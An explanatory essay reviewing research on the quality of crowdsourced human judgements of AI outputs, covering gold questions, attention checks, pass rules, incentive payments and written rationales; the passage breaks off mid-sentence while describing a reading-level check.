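After a pilot study went badly, Mandel and colleagues admitted only workers from the United States, Canada or Singapore who had completed at least 1,000 tasks. In the preprint, their best guess is that bots, software that completes tasks in place of a person, got in anyway. They dropped this explanation from the 2020 version.

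Other evidence from the period makes a sudden influx of bots look doubtful. For *The micro-task market for lemons* (2021), Ahler, Roush and Sood ran three surveys on Mechanical Turk between 2018 and 2020. Every respondent who took a test designed to detect software from mouse movements passed it. But about a quarter of the 2,000 responses from August 2018 looked untrustworthy for other reasons. Some came from duplicate, foreign or blacklisted internet addresses, and some came from people who claimed an unlikely combination of rare traits, such as an artificial limb and a gang member in the family. Suspicious addresses accounted for 20% of responses in 2018 and 18% in two studies from 2015, so they had not suddenly become common.

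The entry requirement that Mandel and colleagues added should also have helped. In the July 2020 survey, Ahler and colleagues counted about 35% of all responses as poor on their broadest definition, but only about 10% of responses from workers who reported more than 1,000 completed tasks. These findings don't rule out bots in Experiment 4, because they come from opinion surveys and because a person can pass a bot test and then let software fill in the rest.

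A simpler explanation is that the workers in Experiment 4 chose which task to do. Mechanical Turk had no convenient way to pay people different amounts within one job, so Mandel and colleagues advertised the rule-writing task separately, at $3.62 for about 21 minutes' work. They acknowledge that people who wanted a straightforward task probably took the yes-or-no one instead. If those people were the least willing to think hard, precision would have fallen even without bots.

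### Paying for safe answers

The 2020 version includes one more experiment, in which mistakes cost some workers money. Mandel and colleagues had 299 workers play CarefulCar, a game about steering an autonomous car along a network of roads. Roadblocks destroy the car, one-way roads carry it along, and patches of ice send it in a random direction. After three practice levels, each worker judged whether it was safe for the car to move in a particular direction in each of eight situations. Everyone received $0.90.

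Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned the workers to three groups. In the first, each worker started with a bonus of 20 cents, lost five cents for every unsafe move they called safe, and gained one cent for every safe move they called safe. Workers in the second group believed their answers would change the next worker's bonus in the same way. This was untrue, and the researchers told them so afterwards. The third group had no bonus at stake.

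Someone trying to maximise their bonus should call a move safe only if they are more than five-sixths (about 83%) sure, so these workers should have been more reluctant to say "yes".

On five of the eight questions, at least 90% of every group gave the right answer, so the bonus had almost no room to make a difference. On the other three, workers with their own money at stake did say "yes" slightly less often than those with none:

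| Situation | Own bonus at stake | No bonus at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Certain crash after several moves | 40% "yes" | 42% "yes" |
| 25% chance of a crash | 25% "yes" | 31% "yes" |
| 1.2% chance of a crash | 38% "yes" | 45% "yes" |

Differences this small could easily be chance (p = 0.37 for the 25% risk). Mandel and colleagues report only one significant difference on these questions, between workers risking their own bonus and workers risking someone else's, 39% of whom accepted the 25% risk (p = 0.04). The researchers call the evidence fairly mild. If the extra caution is real, it lowered approvals for both risks, although the bonus amounts meant workers should have refused the 25% risk and accepted the 1.2% risk.

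Larger bonuses might have worked better. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, a 2015 set of Mechanical Turk experiments, found that performance-based pay improves work on some tasks but not others, and only when the bonus is large enough.

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) also reports that workers on a fixed rate may already believe they will be paid only for good work. The CarefulCar workers without a bonus may have been careful for that reason, and those with a bonus had at most 20 cents to lose.

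Mandel and colleagues designed the game mainly to test whether people would call a move unsafe because of a crash several moves later. Most did, as long as the chain of moves was short. When a move put the car in a square where every exit led straight into a roadblock, at most 6% of any group called the move safe.

In two of the longer situations, the move would take the car to a square where two of the three exits led into roadblocks and the third was a one-way road. In one situation, that road led to safety, and at least 90% of each group correctly approved the move. In the other, it led to a square with no safe exit, but between 40% and 51% still approved the move. Many of the workers who approved it had probably stopped looking once they found an exit that wasn't blocked, and the prospect of losing five cents did little to make them look further.

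## Do questions with known answers make annotators careful, or only remove careless ones?

CarefulCar could pay for safe answers because its researchers already knew which moves were safe. Most requesters don't know the right answers, which is why they hire annotators. Gold questions partly solve this problem. The requester knows the answers to a few items and uses an annotator's answers to those items to decide whether to keep, or pay for, the rest of their work.

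There is good evidence that gold questions remove some careless people. The evidence that they make anyone more careful is much weaker, and a badly chosen set of questions can remove the wrong people.

### Making gold questions

Usually an expert labels a batch of ordinary items, and the requester scatters them through the task without marking them. This mainly takes the expert's time. Mandel and colleagues got their positive gold without extra labeling from the experts who wrote the hints, but they had to label negative gold by hand. Finding negative gold would take longer in a task where the AI system's actions are nearly always fine. Their example is a car's brake, which is safe to use almost anywhere, so an expert might look through many situations before finding one where the answer is "no". Software can make negative gold by putting typical mistakes into correct items, but experts still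 have to identify those mistakes.

Attention checks are cheaper than gold questions because they need no expert, but they test less. Anyone who reads a typical check, such as "Please select the first option", can pass it, whereas a gold question requires the same judgement as the real items.

Jonell, Kucherenko and colleagues (2020), in *Can we trust online crowdworkers?*, gave 72 people both kinds of test. The participants watched 21 pairs of videos of an animated character and said which video showed more human-like movement. In four pairs, a written or spoken message told them to report the video as broken. Two other pairs showed the same video twice, so the right answer was that there was no difference. Sixty-nine people followed all four instructions, but 32 of the 72 gave a wrong answer on at least one pair of identical videos. Some of them may have assumed that there had to be a difference.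 (The three people who missed an instruction were all in a laboratory with a researcher in the room.)

An attention check is even less informative when the task calls for a contested judgement. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) recruited eight people to judge whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. They required at least 80% on the attention checks in a qualifying test, and excluded one person who got two out of three right. They also excluded a person who passed the checks but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the other annotators on whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively.

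A kappa of 0.13 doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful annotator with unusual political views could score that low, and excluding the person who disagrees most will always raise agreement among the rest. Even among the six who stayed, one labelled 34% of 200 comments in a pilot round as anti-immigrant, while another labelled 15.5% of them that way. This looks like a difference in threshold, which no attention check could detect.

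### The annotator who always says "yes"

Ipeirotis (2011) described, in a talk on crowdsourcing, a real worker who labeled websites with film-style ratings such as G and X. The worker gave a G to 99.9% of the sites that deserved a G and 99.2% of those that deserved an X. If nine in ten sites were G, the worker would be right 90% of the time without looking at any. A requester would notice the problem only by scoring the two kinds of site separately.

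In a yes-or-no task, someone who always says "yes" gets every gold question whose answer is "yes" right. Adding more of these questions makes the problem worse, because careful people sometimes get one wrong and the person who always says "yes" never does.

Suppose 100 annotators judge a set of items, a fifth of which are acceptable. Sixty are careful and correctly judge 90% of the acceptable items and 90% of the unacceptable ones, 20 flip a coin, and 20 always say "yes". The requester excludes anyone who gets a question with a known answer wrong.

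| Gold questions | Careful people kept | Coin-flippers kept | Always-"yes" people kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 20 | 37% |
| One positive | 54 | 10 | 20 | 38% |
| Five positive | 35 | 1 | 20 | 35% |
| One positive, one negative | 49 | 5 | 0 | 61% |
| Three positive, two negative | 35 | 1 | 0 | 68% |

Screening annotators with five gold questions whose correct answer is "yes" works slightly worse than using no gold questions. It removes nearly everyone who answers at random, but it also removes 25 careful annotators and keeps everyone who always answers "yes". Using one gold question with a "yes" answer and one with a "no" answer is far more useful.

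The baseline version of Riddle Books had this weakness because each task had one gold question, and its correct answer was always "yes". A worker who always said "yes" would be certain to avoid removal, while one with 90% accuracy who completed all five permitted rounds would have a 59% chance.

Choosing gold questions at random from a set of labelled items won't reliably give a good mix of acceptable and unacceptable items. If 5% of the items are unacceptable, five random gold questions will all use acceptable items 77% of the time.

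Fake gold could help because it supplies any number of negative gold questions without an expert. It also makes them harder to memorise. The hand-labelled negative questions in Riddle Books paired the same hint with the same diagram every time, so annotators could learn to recognise them. With fake gold, the diagram changes each time, so remembering earlier screens doesn't directly help.

However, the made-up hint is wrong for every diagram, so an annotator can reject it without looking at the diagram. Fake gold catches people who approve everything or who haven't understood what a hint is for, but it doesn't test whether annotators can match a hint to a diagram. In that respect, it is closer to an attention check than to ordinary negative gold. This may be partly why precision with fake gold alone fell back to about the baseline in the later Riddle Books experiments.

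### What a strict pass rule costs

Even with a good mix, a requester who allows no mistakes on the gold questions can lose many good annotators. If a person gets each question right with probability $p$, and their answers are independent, they get all $n$ gold questions right with probability $p^n$. With five yes-or-no questions, the requester would reject about 97% of people who guess ($1 - 0.5^5$), but also about 41% of people who are right 90% of the time ($1 - 0.9^5$).

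A longer test that allows a few mistakes works better:

| Pass rule | Guesser passes | 90%-accurate annotator passes | Guessers among those who pass, if half of all annotators guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 out of 5 | 3% | 59% | 5% |
| At least 4 out of 5 | 19% | 92% | 17% |
| At least 8 out of 10 | 5% | 93% | 6% |
| 10 out of 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 0.3% |

Requiring eight correct answers out of ten keeps out guessers almost as well as requiring five out of five, and rejects only 7% of the good annotators.

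In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024) discarded 113 of 273 submissions (41%) under a fairly lenient rule. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate ten replies from a search assistant and to pick the best summary of each reply from three sentences. They rejected anyone who got four or more of the ten summaries wrong. A guesser would pass this test about 2% of the time, and a 90%-accurate reader would pass about 99% of the time. This many submissions failed even though the researchers had admitted only US workers with more than 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 97%.

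A competent reader should pass easily, so most of those 113 submissions probably came from people who weren't reading properly, unless the summaries were harder to tell apart than the researchers thought. But even the 160 people who passed didn't give significantly lower ratings for factuality, fairness or completeness to replies with planted flaws, such as factual errors, one-sidedness or missing information. Łajewska and colleagues suggest that people may need expert knowledge of the topic to spot such problems, and a reading test can't give them that knowledge.

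Wrongful exclusion also hurts workers. On Mechanical Turk, a rejected worker normally loses the payment, and their approval rating, which helps them qualify for later tasks, drops. A requester can reduce this harm by paying everyone and excluding doubtful answers from the data, or by making only a bonus depend on the checks. Jonell and colleagues paid $3.90 for finishing and a $5.50 bonus for passing most of the instructed checks.

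### How many gold questions are enough?

Every gold question takes up an answer that the annotator could have given on a real item. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best compromise for tasks in which people estimate a number, such as a price. In their simplest model, each worker's estimates are off by a constant personal bias plus some random noise. The requester measures the bias on $k$ gold questions and subtracts it from the worker's other answers. The expected squared error on a real item is then

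$$\frac{\sigma^2}{r}\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $r$ is the number of workers who answer each real item. More gold questions make the bracket smaller, but they also leave fewer answers for the real items, which lowers $r$. The best number turns out to be roughly the square root of the total number of questions per worker, so about ten for someone who answers 100. If workers also differ in how noisy their answers are, the best number rises to about 15.

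The requester needs far fewer gold questions if they also score workers on how well the workers agree with one another about the real items. According to the theory, if each worker answers 100 questions and there are 10,000 real items, the requester should use about one gold question per worker. The theory's predictions closely matched simulations and two real data sets, in which people guessed the prices of household goods and the margins of American football games.

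The square-root rule is only a rough guide for verdicts on AI outputs. In the price model, a biased worker becomes useful once the requester corrects for the bias, but most requesters use gold questions to exclude people. Scoring workers by agreement also assumes that the majority is usually right. That assumption looks unsafe for a task like Riddle Books, where almost three quarters of the "yes" answers in the baseline version were wrong.

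Under the rule, a worker who answers 34 questions, the maximum on Riddle Books, should get five or six gold questions. A baseline worker who stayed for all five rounds got five, so the number was about right and the lack of negative gold was the bigger problem.

### Gold questions for preference data

Few pairs of chatbot replies have an answer certain enough to serve as gold questions. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) use a reward model to find candidates, choosing the pairs whose predicted preference probability is furthest from one half. On most of the six preference data sets they tested, the model's choice matched the existing label for more than 90% of the pairs in the tenth where it was most confident.

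Liu, Cai and colleagues want gold questions to have clear answers and to look like the ordinary items, so that annotators treat both the same way. They recommend a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, partly because a small set is easier to exploit.

The reward model may have picked up earlier annotators' bad habits. If it has learned to favour replies with impressive links, it may be most confident about pairs where one reply has them, and gold questions made from those pairs would penalise annotators who checked the links. The researchers suggest that experts could review the candidate questions before use, which should catch some of these cases. Even with expert review, gold questions with obvious answers don't show how much effort someone puts into the close calls that make up so much of preference data.

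The same paper models how an annotator might respond to the test when the company pays a basic wage plus a bonus for passing a cutoff on the gold questions. If the annotator's effort were fixed, a longer test would be much better at separating good work from bad, because the role of luck shrinks exponentially with the number of questions. But a longer test is also less likely to fail a good worker by bad luck, so the worker can reduce their effort to nearer the level the cutoff requires and still expect the bonus.

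Because of this, the company's loss, compared with seeing effort directly, shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of gold questions. Going from 25 gold questions to 100 would cut the loss by a factor of about 2.4. If the company instead paid in proportion to the results on the gold questions, the loss would shrink as $1/n$, and the same increase would cut it by a factor of four. *How Humans Help LLMs*, which shares most of its authors with the gold-question paper, proves that no payment scheme can make the loss shrink faster than $1/n$. Liu, Cai and colleagues still see an advantage in the cutoff because it gives the company firmer control over how hard the annotator works.

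All this assumes that annotators know the payment rule and adjust their effort to it precisely. That may be roughly true of someone who labels thousands of pairs for the same company, but it is less plausible for someone who spends five minutes on a task and never returns.

Liu, Cai and colleagues also ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific. Each annotator saw nine pairs of replies to troubling requests and chose the safer reply in each pair. Two of the nine pairs decided whether they got a bonus worth half the basic payment. For 45 annotators, these two were real gold questions, chosen by reward model. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to choose a particular reply, which turned them into attention checks. The researchers then compared accuracy on the seven remaining pairs:

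| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both kinds of check picked out better annotators. The researchers conclude that the real gold questions did it better, but the two gaps differ by only four points, or less than a third of a question per person. Assuming a third of each group failed, the standard error of that difference would be about six points, so the experiment was too small to show which check is better.

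One attention check also conflicted with the annotators' general instructions, which were to choose the safer reply. An added sentence told them to pick a reply that explained how to upset an ex-partner on social media over one that advised against it. A conscientious annotator who missed or distrusted that sentence would have failed the check by following the general instructions.

Liu, Cai and colleagues found that people who get two questions right tend to get other questions right too. They also suggest that real gold questions influence annotators' behavior more strongly, but their experiment can't show this because everyone faced some kind of check and could earn a bonus.

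### Do checks change how people work?

Hidden gold questions can make annotators more careful only if they know or suspect the questions are there. Many probably do suspect it, since online workers are known to look out for attention checks. This makes the effect hard to measure, because people who expect a test may work just as carefully on a version of the task without one.

People can also get better at passing checks without doing the task any better. Jonell and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Berinsky, Margolis and Sances, who tried several ways of making survey respondents pay attention. Training strongly increased the number of people who passed the attention checks but didn't improve the data.

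Visible gold is more promising because the requester shows annotators their mistakes. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) tested it on workers who drew boxes around objects in images. Workers learned that an image was a gold question only after drawing all its boxes, so they couldn't save their effort for the tests. Gold questions came at the start and at regular intervals afterwards. The researchers report that annotation improved and that the benefit persisted when the number and size of the objects varied.

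Unlike silent exclusion, telling workers which questions they failed gives them a way to improve. It also lets them object when the supposedly correct answer is wrong. But this feedback may discourage poor workers and lead them to quit, in which case part of the gain would come from filtering.

It is also unclear whether visible gold would work as well for verdicts on AI outputs as for drawing boxes. A worker who sees that a box is too loose can draw the next one tighter, but on Riddle Books, the explanations in the extra tutorial questions didn't visibly raise precision.

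Higher pay might do more than better checks. Jonell and colleagues paid online participants about $28 an hour, and nobody in the study failed more than one of the four instructed checks. An earlier study of similar videos, by some of the same researchers, paid $9 an hour and lost 79% of its participants because they dropped out or failed most of the checks. But the checks also differed. In the earlier study, participants had to report badly distorted sound or pictures without being told to, so we can't tell whether better pay or easier checks made the difference.

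Checks might also affect answers in unwanted ways. Jonell and colleagues describe a disagreement among psychologists about this. Hauser and colleagues argued in 2018 that attention checks could distort results, especially when they are very unlike the rest of the task. In the same year, Kung and colleagues found that common checks did not damage the validity of the scales in several classic experiments.

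For yes-or-no verdicts, the most likely side effect is a higher threshold for saying "yes". An annotator who has just seen an obviously absurd hint may become suspicious and say "no" more often to real hints. Researchers could easily mistake the resulting rise in precision for greater care.

A requester could test whether gold questions change how annotators judge in a particular task by giving everyone the same items but telling only a random half about the gold questions. The requester would then compare the two halves' discrimination and thresholds before excluding anyone.

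## Does having to explain an answer improve it?

Gold questions are hard to find when no answer is certain to be right, such as when annotators compare two decent chatbot replies. A requester can still use two-sided explanation, which requires annotators to write a reason whichever answer they choose, because it doesn't need an answer key.

Experiments suggest that requiring annotators to support their answer with something specific from the item can make their judgements considerably more accurate. Asking for an explanation in an open text box improves accuracy less reliably. Annotators often have only a weak preference between AI outputs, so the reason they write may have little to do with why they chose as they did.

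### Why a reason might help

The most obvious benefit of requiring an explanation is that annotators have to look for a reason, and may notice along the way that their answer is wrong. But they usually write the explanation after choosing, so it can improve the answer only if they go back and change it, or if they think of a reason before choosing because they know they will be asked for one.

Annotators may also take more care because they expect someone to read their explanations. That expectation could help even if nobody ever reads them.

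A third possibility has to do with the cost of cheating. Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008), in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, recommend designing tasks so that a convincing fake answer takes at least as much effort as an honest one. Clicking "Yes" at random takes a second. Inventing a believable reason for a random answer means reading the item, and by then the annotator might as well judge it properly. (This assumes that annotators do their own writing, which is no longer safe now that a language model can do it for them.)

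Finally, requesters can check the written reasons. Empty or copied reasons reveal careless annotators, and a good reason can show that an unexpected answer was right. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (*Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, 2020) learned the value of written reasons from a pilot study on search results. The crowd and one of the researchers largely agreed with each other but not with the official answers. The researchers never found out why, because the official judges had left no reasons.

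A compulsory text box may also improve the data simply by driving impatient workers away.

### An open box invites empty text

Kittur and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate the quality of 14 Wikipedia articles on a seven-point scale, for five cents a rating. The workers also had to write how the article could be improved, mainly so the researchers could check whether they had read it. The researchers then compared the ratings with those of Wikipedia administrators.

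The comment box exposed a lot of carelessness but evidently didn't prevent it. Of the 210 comments, 102 were useless, such as "None" or the same suggestion pasted under every article. Eight of the 58 workers produced nearly three quarters of the ratings that looked suspicious because of their comments or speed.

A second experiment added questions before the rating. Workers had to count the article's references, images and sections, and give four to six keywords that summarised it. They then rated the article and explained their rating in a text box.

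| Measure | Text box only | Text box and checkable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Useless comments | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Median time | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Ratings finished in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Correlation with administrators' ratings | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Both experiments had a text box, so the box can't explain the improvement. The checkable questions probably explain it, but the researchers ran the two versions one after the other instead of randomly assigning workers to them. The fall in useless comments may also have been smaller than it looks, because the first figure counts bad suggestions and the second seems to count bad summaries.

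It is less clear that the ratings themselves improved. With only 14 articles, the rise in correlation from 0.50 to 0.66 could easily be chance, even though only the second figure is significantly above zero. The new questions may also have raised the correlation partly by putting off workers who wanted to click through as many articles as possible. The share of workers who rated eight or more articles fell from 16% to 5%.

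Checkable questions can also influence what annotators value. Kittur and colleagues think the ratings moved closer to the administrators' partly because the questions drew attention to things experts look at, such as references. Pointing annotators to references is useful when they judge an encyclopedia article, but it could easily backfire with chatbot replies, since Anthropic's annotators already favoured replies with links that didn't work.

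### Quoting the evidence

Kutlu and colleagues asked workers for a quotation instead of a free-text explanation. Workers read a description of what someone was searching for, looked at a web page, and rated its relevance on a four-point scale from "Definitely Not Relevant" to "Definitely Relevant". In one version, they also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page that supported their rating. The researchers call this excerpt a rationale.

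Each version collected five ratings for each of 700 pages. Any Mechanical Turk worker could do the task, and it had no gold questions. For the main comparison, the researchers ignored the excerpts and checked the ratings against official judgements from TREC, a long-running programme for evaluating search technology. The accuracy figures below treat each page as either relevant or not.

| Measure | Rating only | Rating with excerpt |
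|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one judge | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote among five | 84% | 92% |
| Agreement between judges (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time for experienced workers | 27 s | 29 s |

The rise in accuracy from 65% to 80% looks like better judgement and not just a stricter threshold. About 54% of the pages were relevant, so judges could not score well by giving mostly one answer. A change in threshold alone could explain the rise only if judges in the first version had misjudged roughly two thirds or more of either the relevant or the irrelevant pages, and almost none of the others.

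The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the published figures don't quite fit together. If single judges were right 65% of the time and agreed with one another as often as a kappa of 0.61 implies, a simple majority of five could have been right on at most 78% of the pages. The researchers report 84%. (They took the vote on the four-point scale, where lucky ties could account for some of the gap.)

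They later lost more than half of the data, but the remaining 43% shows a similar gain for single judges. Workers who completed at least 20 tasks were right 63% of the time without excerpts and 78.5% with them. For less experienced workers, the figures were 61.5% and 74.7%. So the version with excerpts didn't do better merely because more experienced workers chose it.

The version that required an excerpt may still have attracted or kept more conscientious people. Both versions paid five cents, and the researchers acknowledge that workers who expected the excerpt to take longer may have avoided the task, quit or rushed. Impatient workers would presumably prefer the version without excerpts, and their work there would make giving reasons look more helpful than it is.

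The time figures are encouraging, but they apply only to experienced workers, who made up 8% of the workforce and did about half of the judgements. These workers were slower at first when they had to paste in excerpts, but the difference almost disappeared as they got used to the task. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to find the relevant passage anyway, so pasting it in adds little time. But in an earlier study by other researchers, giving reasons doubled the annotation time, even though the annotators were one of its authors and two students.

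With excerpts, three judgements per page gave almost 90% accuracy, compared with 84% for five judgements without them. A requester could therefore buy three judgements with excerpts instead of five without, pay two thirds more for each, and get more accurate results for the same money.

Another version used the excerpts to help others check the work. One worker rated the page and pasted in an excerpt, then four reviewers saw both and either confirmed or changed the rating. Kutlu and colleagues report that the reviewers corrected 82% of the original errors without introducing any new ones. In one case, a worker had marked a page as "Definitely Not Relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but had pasted in a passage about dogs that needed homes. The reviewer caught the mistake immediately. No group of reviewers saw the rating without the excerpt, so we can't tell how much of the improvement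 came from the excerpt and how much from having a second look.

Quotations work badly as justification for some answers, such as a rating of "not relevant". A single passage can show that a page is relevant, but not that the whole page is irrelevant. Some workers typed "N/A" when they had to justify that rating.

With AI outputs, the problem is often reversed. An annotator can quote a false sentence to show that a reply is unacceptable, but no quote can show that a reply has no false sentences. An excerpt is therefore least informative when the annotator judges a reply acceptable, which is where a mistake may do the most harm.

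### Justifying an answer and reconsidering it

Kutlu and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment on image labelling in which written justifications alone didn't improve accuracy. In *MicroTalk* (2016), Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues found a modest gain from free-text reasons and a further gain when workers also had to consider someone else's argument.

In their task, workers read a sentence and decided whether it showed that a particular person had lived in a particular place. This is harder than it sounds because the guidelines contain some odd rules. For example, working in a city doesn't count as living there, but a national official counts as having lived in the country they represent, so a sentence that calls someone the president of Botswana is enough to show that he lived there.

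All workers trained on five gold questions, and those who got at least three right stayed in the study. One group of 51 workers then only answered the questions. Another group of 116 answered each question, explained their answer in a text box, read an argument for the opposite answer, and could then change their answer.

| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 59% |
| First answer, when workers also had to justify and reconsider | 66% |
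| Final answer, after reading the opposing argument | 71% |

The rise from 59% to 66% is statistically significant (p = 0.022), and Drapeau and colleagues attribute it to workers having to justify their answers. Since workers gave these answers before writing anything about the question, they must have thought ahead or learned something from earlier questions. But they had also read opposing arguments on those earlier questions, which could have taught them the guidelines. The experiment had no group that justified its answers without reconsidering them, so it can't separate the two effects. The researchers acknowledge this and say they also can't rule out that the groups differed in which workers stayed.

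The choice of sentences is a bigger problem. The researchers ranked sentences from an earlier project by how often workers had got them wrong. From the 25 hardest, they used the 20 in which the person had lived in the place. The right answer was therefore always "True", and someone who answered "True" without reading anything would have scored 100%.

All the claims in this experiment were true, so accuracy is just the share of answers that were "True". If having to explain made workers more willing to say "True", for example because they looked up the generous rule about national officials, accuracy would rise even if they were no better at telling true claims from false ones. The experiment would need some false claims to test whether they had improved at that.

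The same reservation applies to the full MicroTalk system, which asks the first worker who gives a particular answer to justify it, and then shows that argument to workers who answer the other way. Drapeau and colleagues compared it with spending the same money on extra answers. MicroTalk reached 84% accuracy, while the best method of combining ordinary answers reached 64%, and adding more workers hardly helped because they kept making the same mistake. (Kutlu and colleagues describe this result the other way round, as a win for simply collecting more answers.)

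The 84% also depended on a filter for good writers. In an early prototype, workers abandoned right answers after reading bad arguments almost as often as they corrected wrong answers after reading good ones. The researchers therefore looked for workers whose explanations on the gold questions scored as unusually complex on a standard readability formula. These workers got 63% of their first answers right, no better than the group as a whole, but 78% after reading the opposing argument.

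Anthropic conjectured in 2022 that people who write well also judge well. In MicroTalk, people who wrote more complex explanations didn't give better first answers. They did seem to respond better to other people's arguments, but the right answer was always "True", so they may simply have been easier to persuade of it.

### Written reasons for judgements of AI outputs

Some collections of judgements on language models now routinely include reasons. HelpSteer3, a large set of preferences between chatbot replies that NVIDIA released in 2025, includes annotators' written reasons for their choices. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023), Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues collected 12,600 judgements of answers, mostly written by language models, to questions about news articles. Eight carefully selected crowdworkers said how much information was missing from each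 answer, listed the missing sentences and explained their decision.

If every annotator has to give a reason, though, the data can't show whether giving reasons improves the answers. A developer could test this by removing the text box for a random half of the annotators and comparing the two groups' accuracy on items with known answers.

In the study by Wadhwa and colleagues, five people judged each answer. Their agreement on whether it was complete had a kappa of only 0.33, even though they had passed a selection process, explained their judgements and earned about $15 an hour. The explanations helped to show why they disagreed. Annotators often noticed the same missing detail, but one called it minor and another called it major. A requester who saw only the labels might have blamed the disagreement on carelessness.

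Wadhwa and colleagues used annotators' explanations to put their ratings on a common scale. They wrote a scoring guide and had a language model turn each label and explanation into a score from 0 to 100, which brought the scores closer to those that experts gave from the same explanations.

But they left out the labels at both ends of the scale, "complete" and "missing all", because the explanations for these rarely contained enough detail. Two thirds of all the labels were "complete". As with web pages, annotators had more to say about flaws than about their absence, so their explanations were least informative for the answers they had approved.

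### Reasons for a choice nobody made

All this assumes that an annotator's written reason has something to do with their choice. Psychologists have doubted this for decades. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but they explained their choices by citing differences that didn't exist, and nobody mentioned position.

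Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this doubt on preferences between AI outputs, using a technique called choice blindness. Fifty people from Prolific each compared 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's 2022 data. For half of the pairs, a new page then showed them the reply they had chosen and asked why it was better. But on four of these ten pages, the software secretly showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that said they had chosen it.

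Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. In one example, a participant had chosen a reply that explained how Lucifer came to be called the "morning star" by linking the name to the planet Venus. The software then showed the other reply, which said that Lucifer was a planet. The participant praised this reply as specific and accurate.

Wu used language models to sort the explanations by the reply they seemed to describe, and then checked the results by hand:

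| Content of the explanation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this wasn't the reply they chose | 18 | 9% |
| Described the reply they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the reply that replaced it | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

When participants missed the swap, their explanations were about as long as their genuine ones and took about as much time to write, so a requester couldn't have picked them out by looking for short or hasty answers.

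If, as these results suggest, people can defend a choice they never made as readily as one they did make, a good explanation doesn't show that they chose carefully, or even that they would make the same choice again. An annotator who picked a reply because it was longer, or because it was on the left, could sincerely write that it was clearer. The requester would then have a bad label with a convincing reason, which is arguably worse than a bad label alone.

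But only 21% of the explanations clearly described the wrong reply, and more than a third described the one the participant had chosen, so the experiment doesn't show that 91% of explanations are made up. Some people probably noticed the swap and kept quiet, perhaps because they assumed it was a technical fault or didn't want to make a fuss. Nine participants who hadn't objected at the time described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

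Many participants may also have had no preference to defend. Their choices matched the existing labels only 56% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. In earlier experiments that secretly reversed people's answers to moral questions, participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes, which is still not many but suggests that people are harder to fool about things they care about. If so, choice blindness is partly the problem of non-attitudes again, and people asked to explain a preference they don't have will give an explanation without forming a preference.

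Wu's experiment also had no group that chose without expecting to explain, so it can't show whether expecting to explain improves the choice. The gain that Kutlu and colleagues found could be real even if many of the reasons people write are inaccurate. Real annotation platforms also don't secretly swap people's choices, as the experiment did.

But annotators sometimes click the wrong button, and they would then see much the same page as Wu's participants. Most would probably write a reason for the wrong reply without noticing. Wu's page showed only one reply, so showing both, with the choice clearly marked, might help.

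A second person who read the explanations might catch some of these slips. In 87 of Wu's 200 cases, the participant either objected or described the other reply, so someone comparing the explanation with both replies could have seen that something was wrong. That is how the reviewer noticed the misplaced rating about rescue dogs.

Some evidence also suggests that giving reasons can make a preference worse. In a 1991 experiment, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate several strawberry jams. Students who had to analyse why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it agreed less with expert tasters than students who didn't. The usual explanation is that people give too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words. With chatbot replies, that could well be length, formatting or the number of references.

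We shouldn't conclude much from a small study of jam, especially since Kutlu and colleagues found the opposite for web pages. But the tasks differ in a way that may matter for AI outputs. A judge can point to the sentence that makes a page relevant, whereas people find it hard to say why one jam tastes better. Judging whether a hint fits a diagram, or whether a reply contains a false claim, seems more like judging web pages, while choosing the more pleasant of two decent replies may be more like judging jam.

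Wu suggests having annotators state their criteria before they choose. Any reflection would then at least come early enough to affect the answer. But this would also make the task more like the jam experiment, in which students thought about their reasons before rating the jams, so requesters should test it on items with known answers before relying on it for preferences.

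## Why might explaining only the "yes" answers raise precision?

When annotators have to write a reason only for "yes" answers, "no" takes less work, whereas requiring a reason for both makes them equally laborious. The one-sided version of the Riddle Books task was the most successful, with a precision of 87%, compared with 30% for the same task without explanations.

The rule seems to make annotators much more reluctant to say "yes", but it is less clear whether it makes them better judges. A requester who requires explanations for the wrong option can make the more dangerous kind of mistake more common.

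### How "no" becomes the easy answer

The Riddle Books text box appeared only after a worker clicked "Yes" and required at least eight words at a fifth-grade reading level. Text and arrows then reminded workers that they could still change their answer. Changing to "No" let them avoid writing in the one-sided version, but not in the two-sided version.

The software measured reading level with the Flesch–Kincaid formula:

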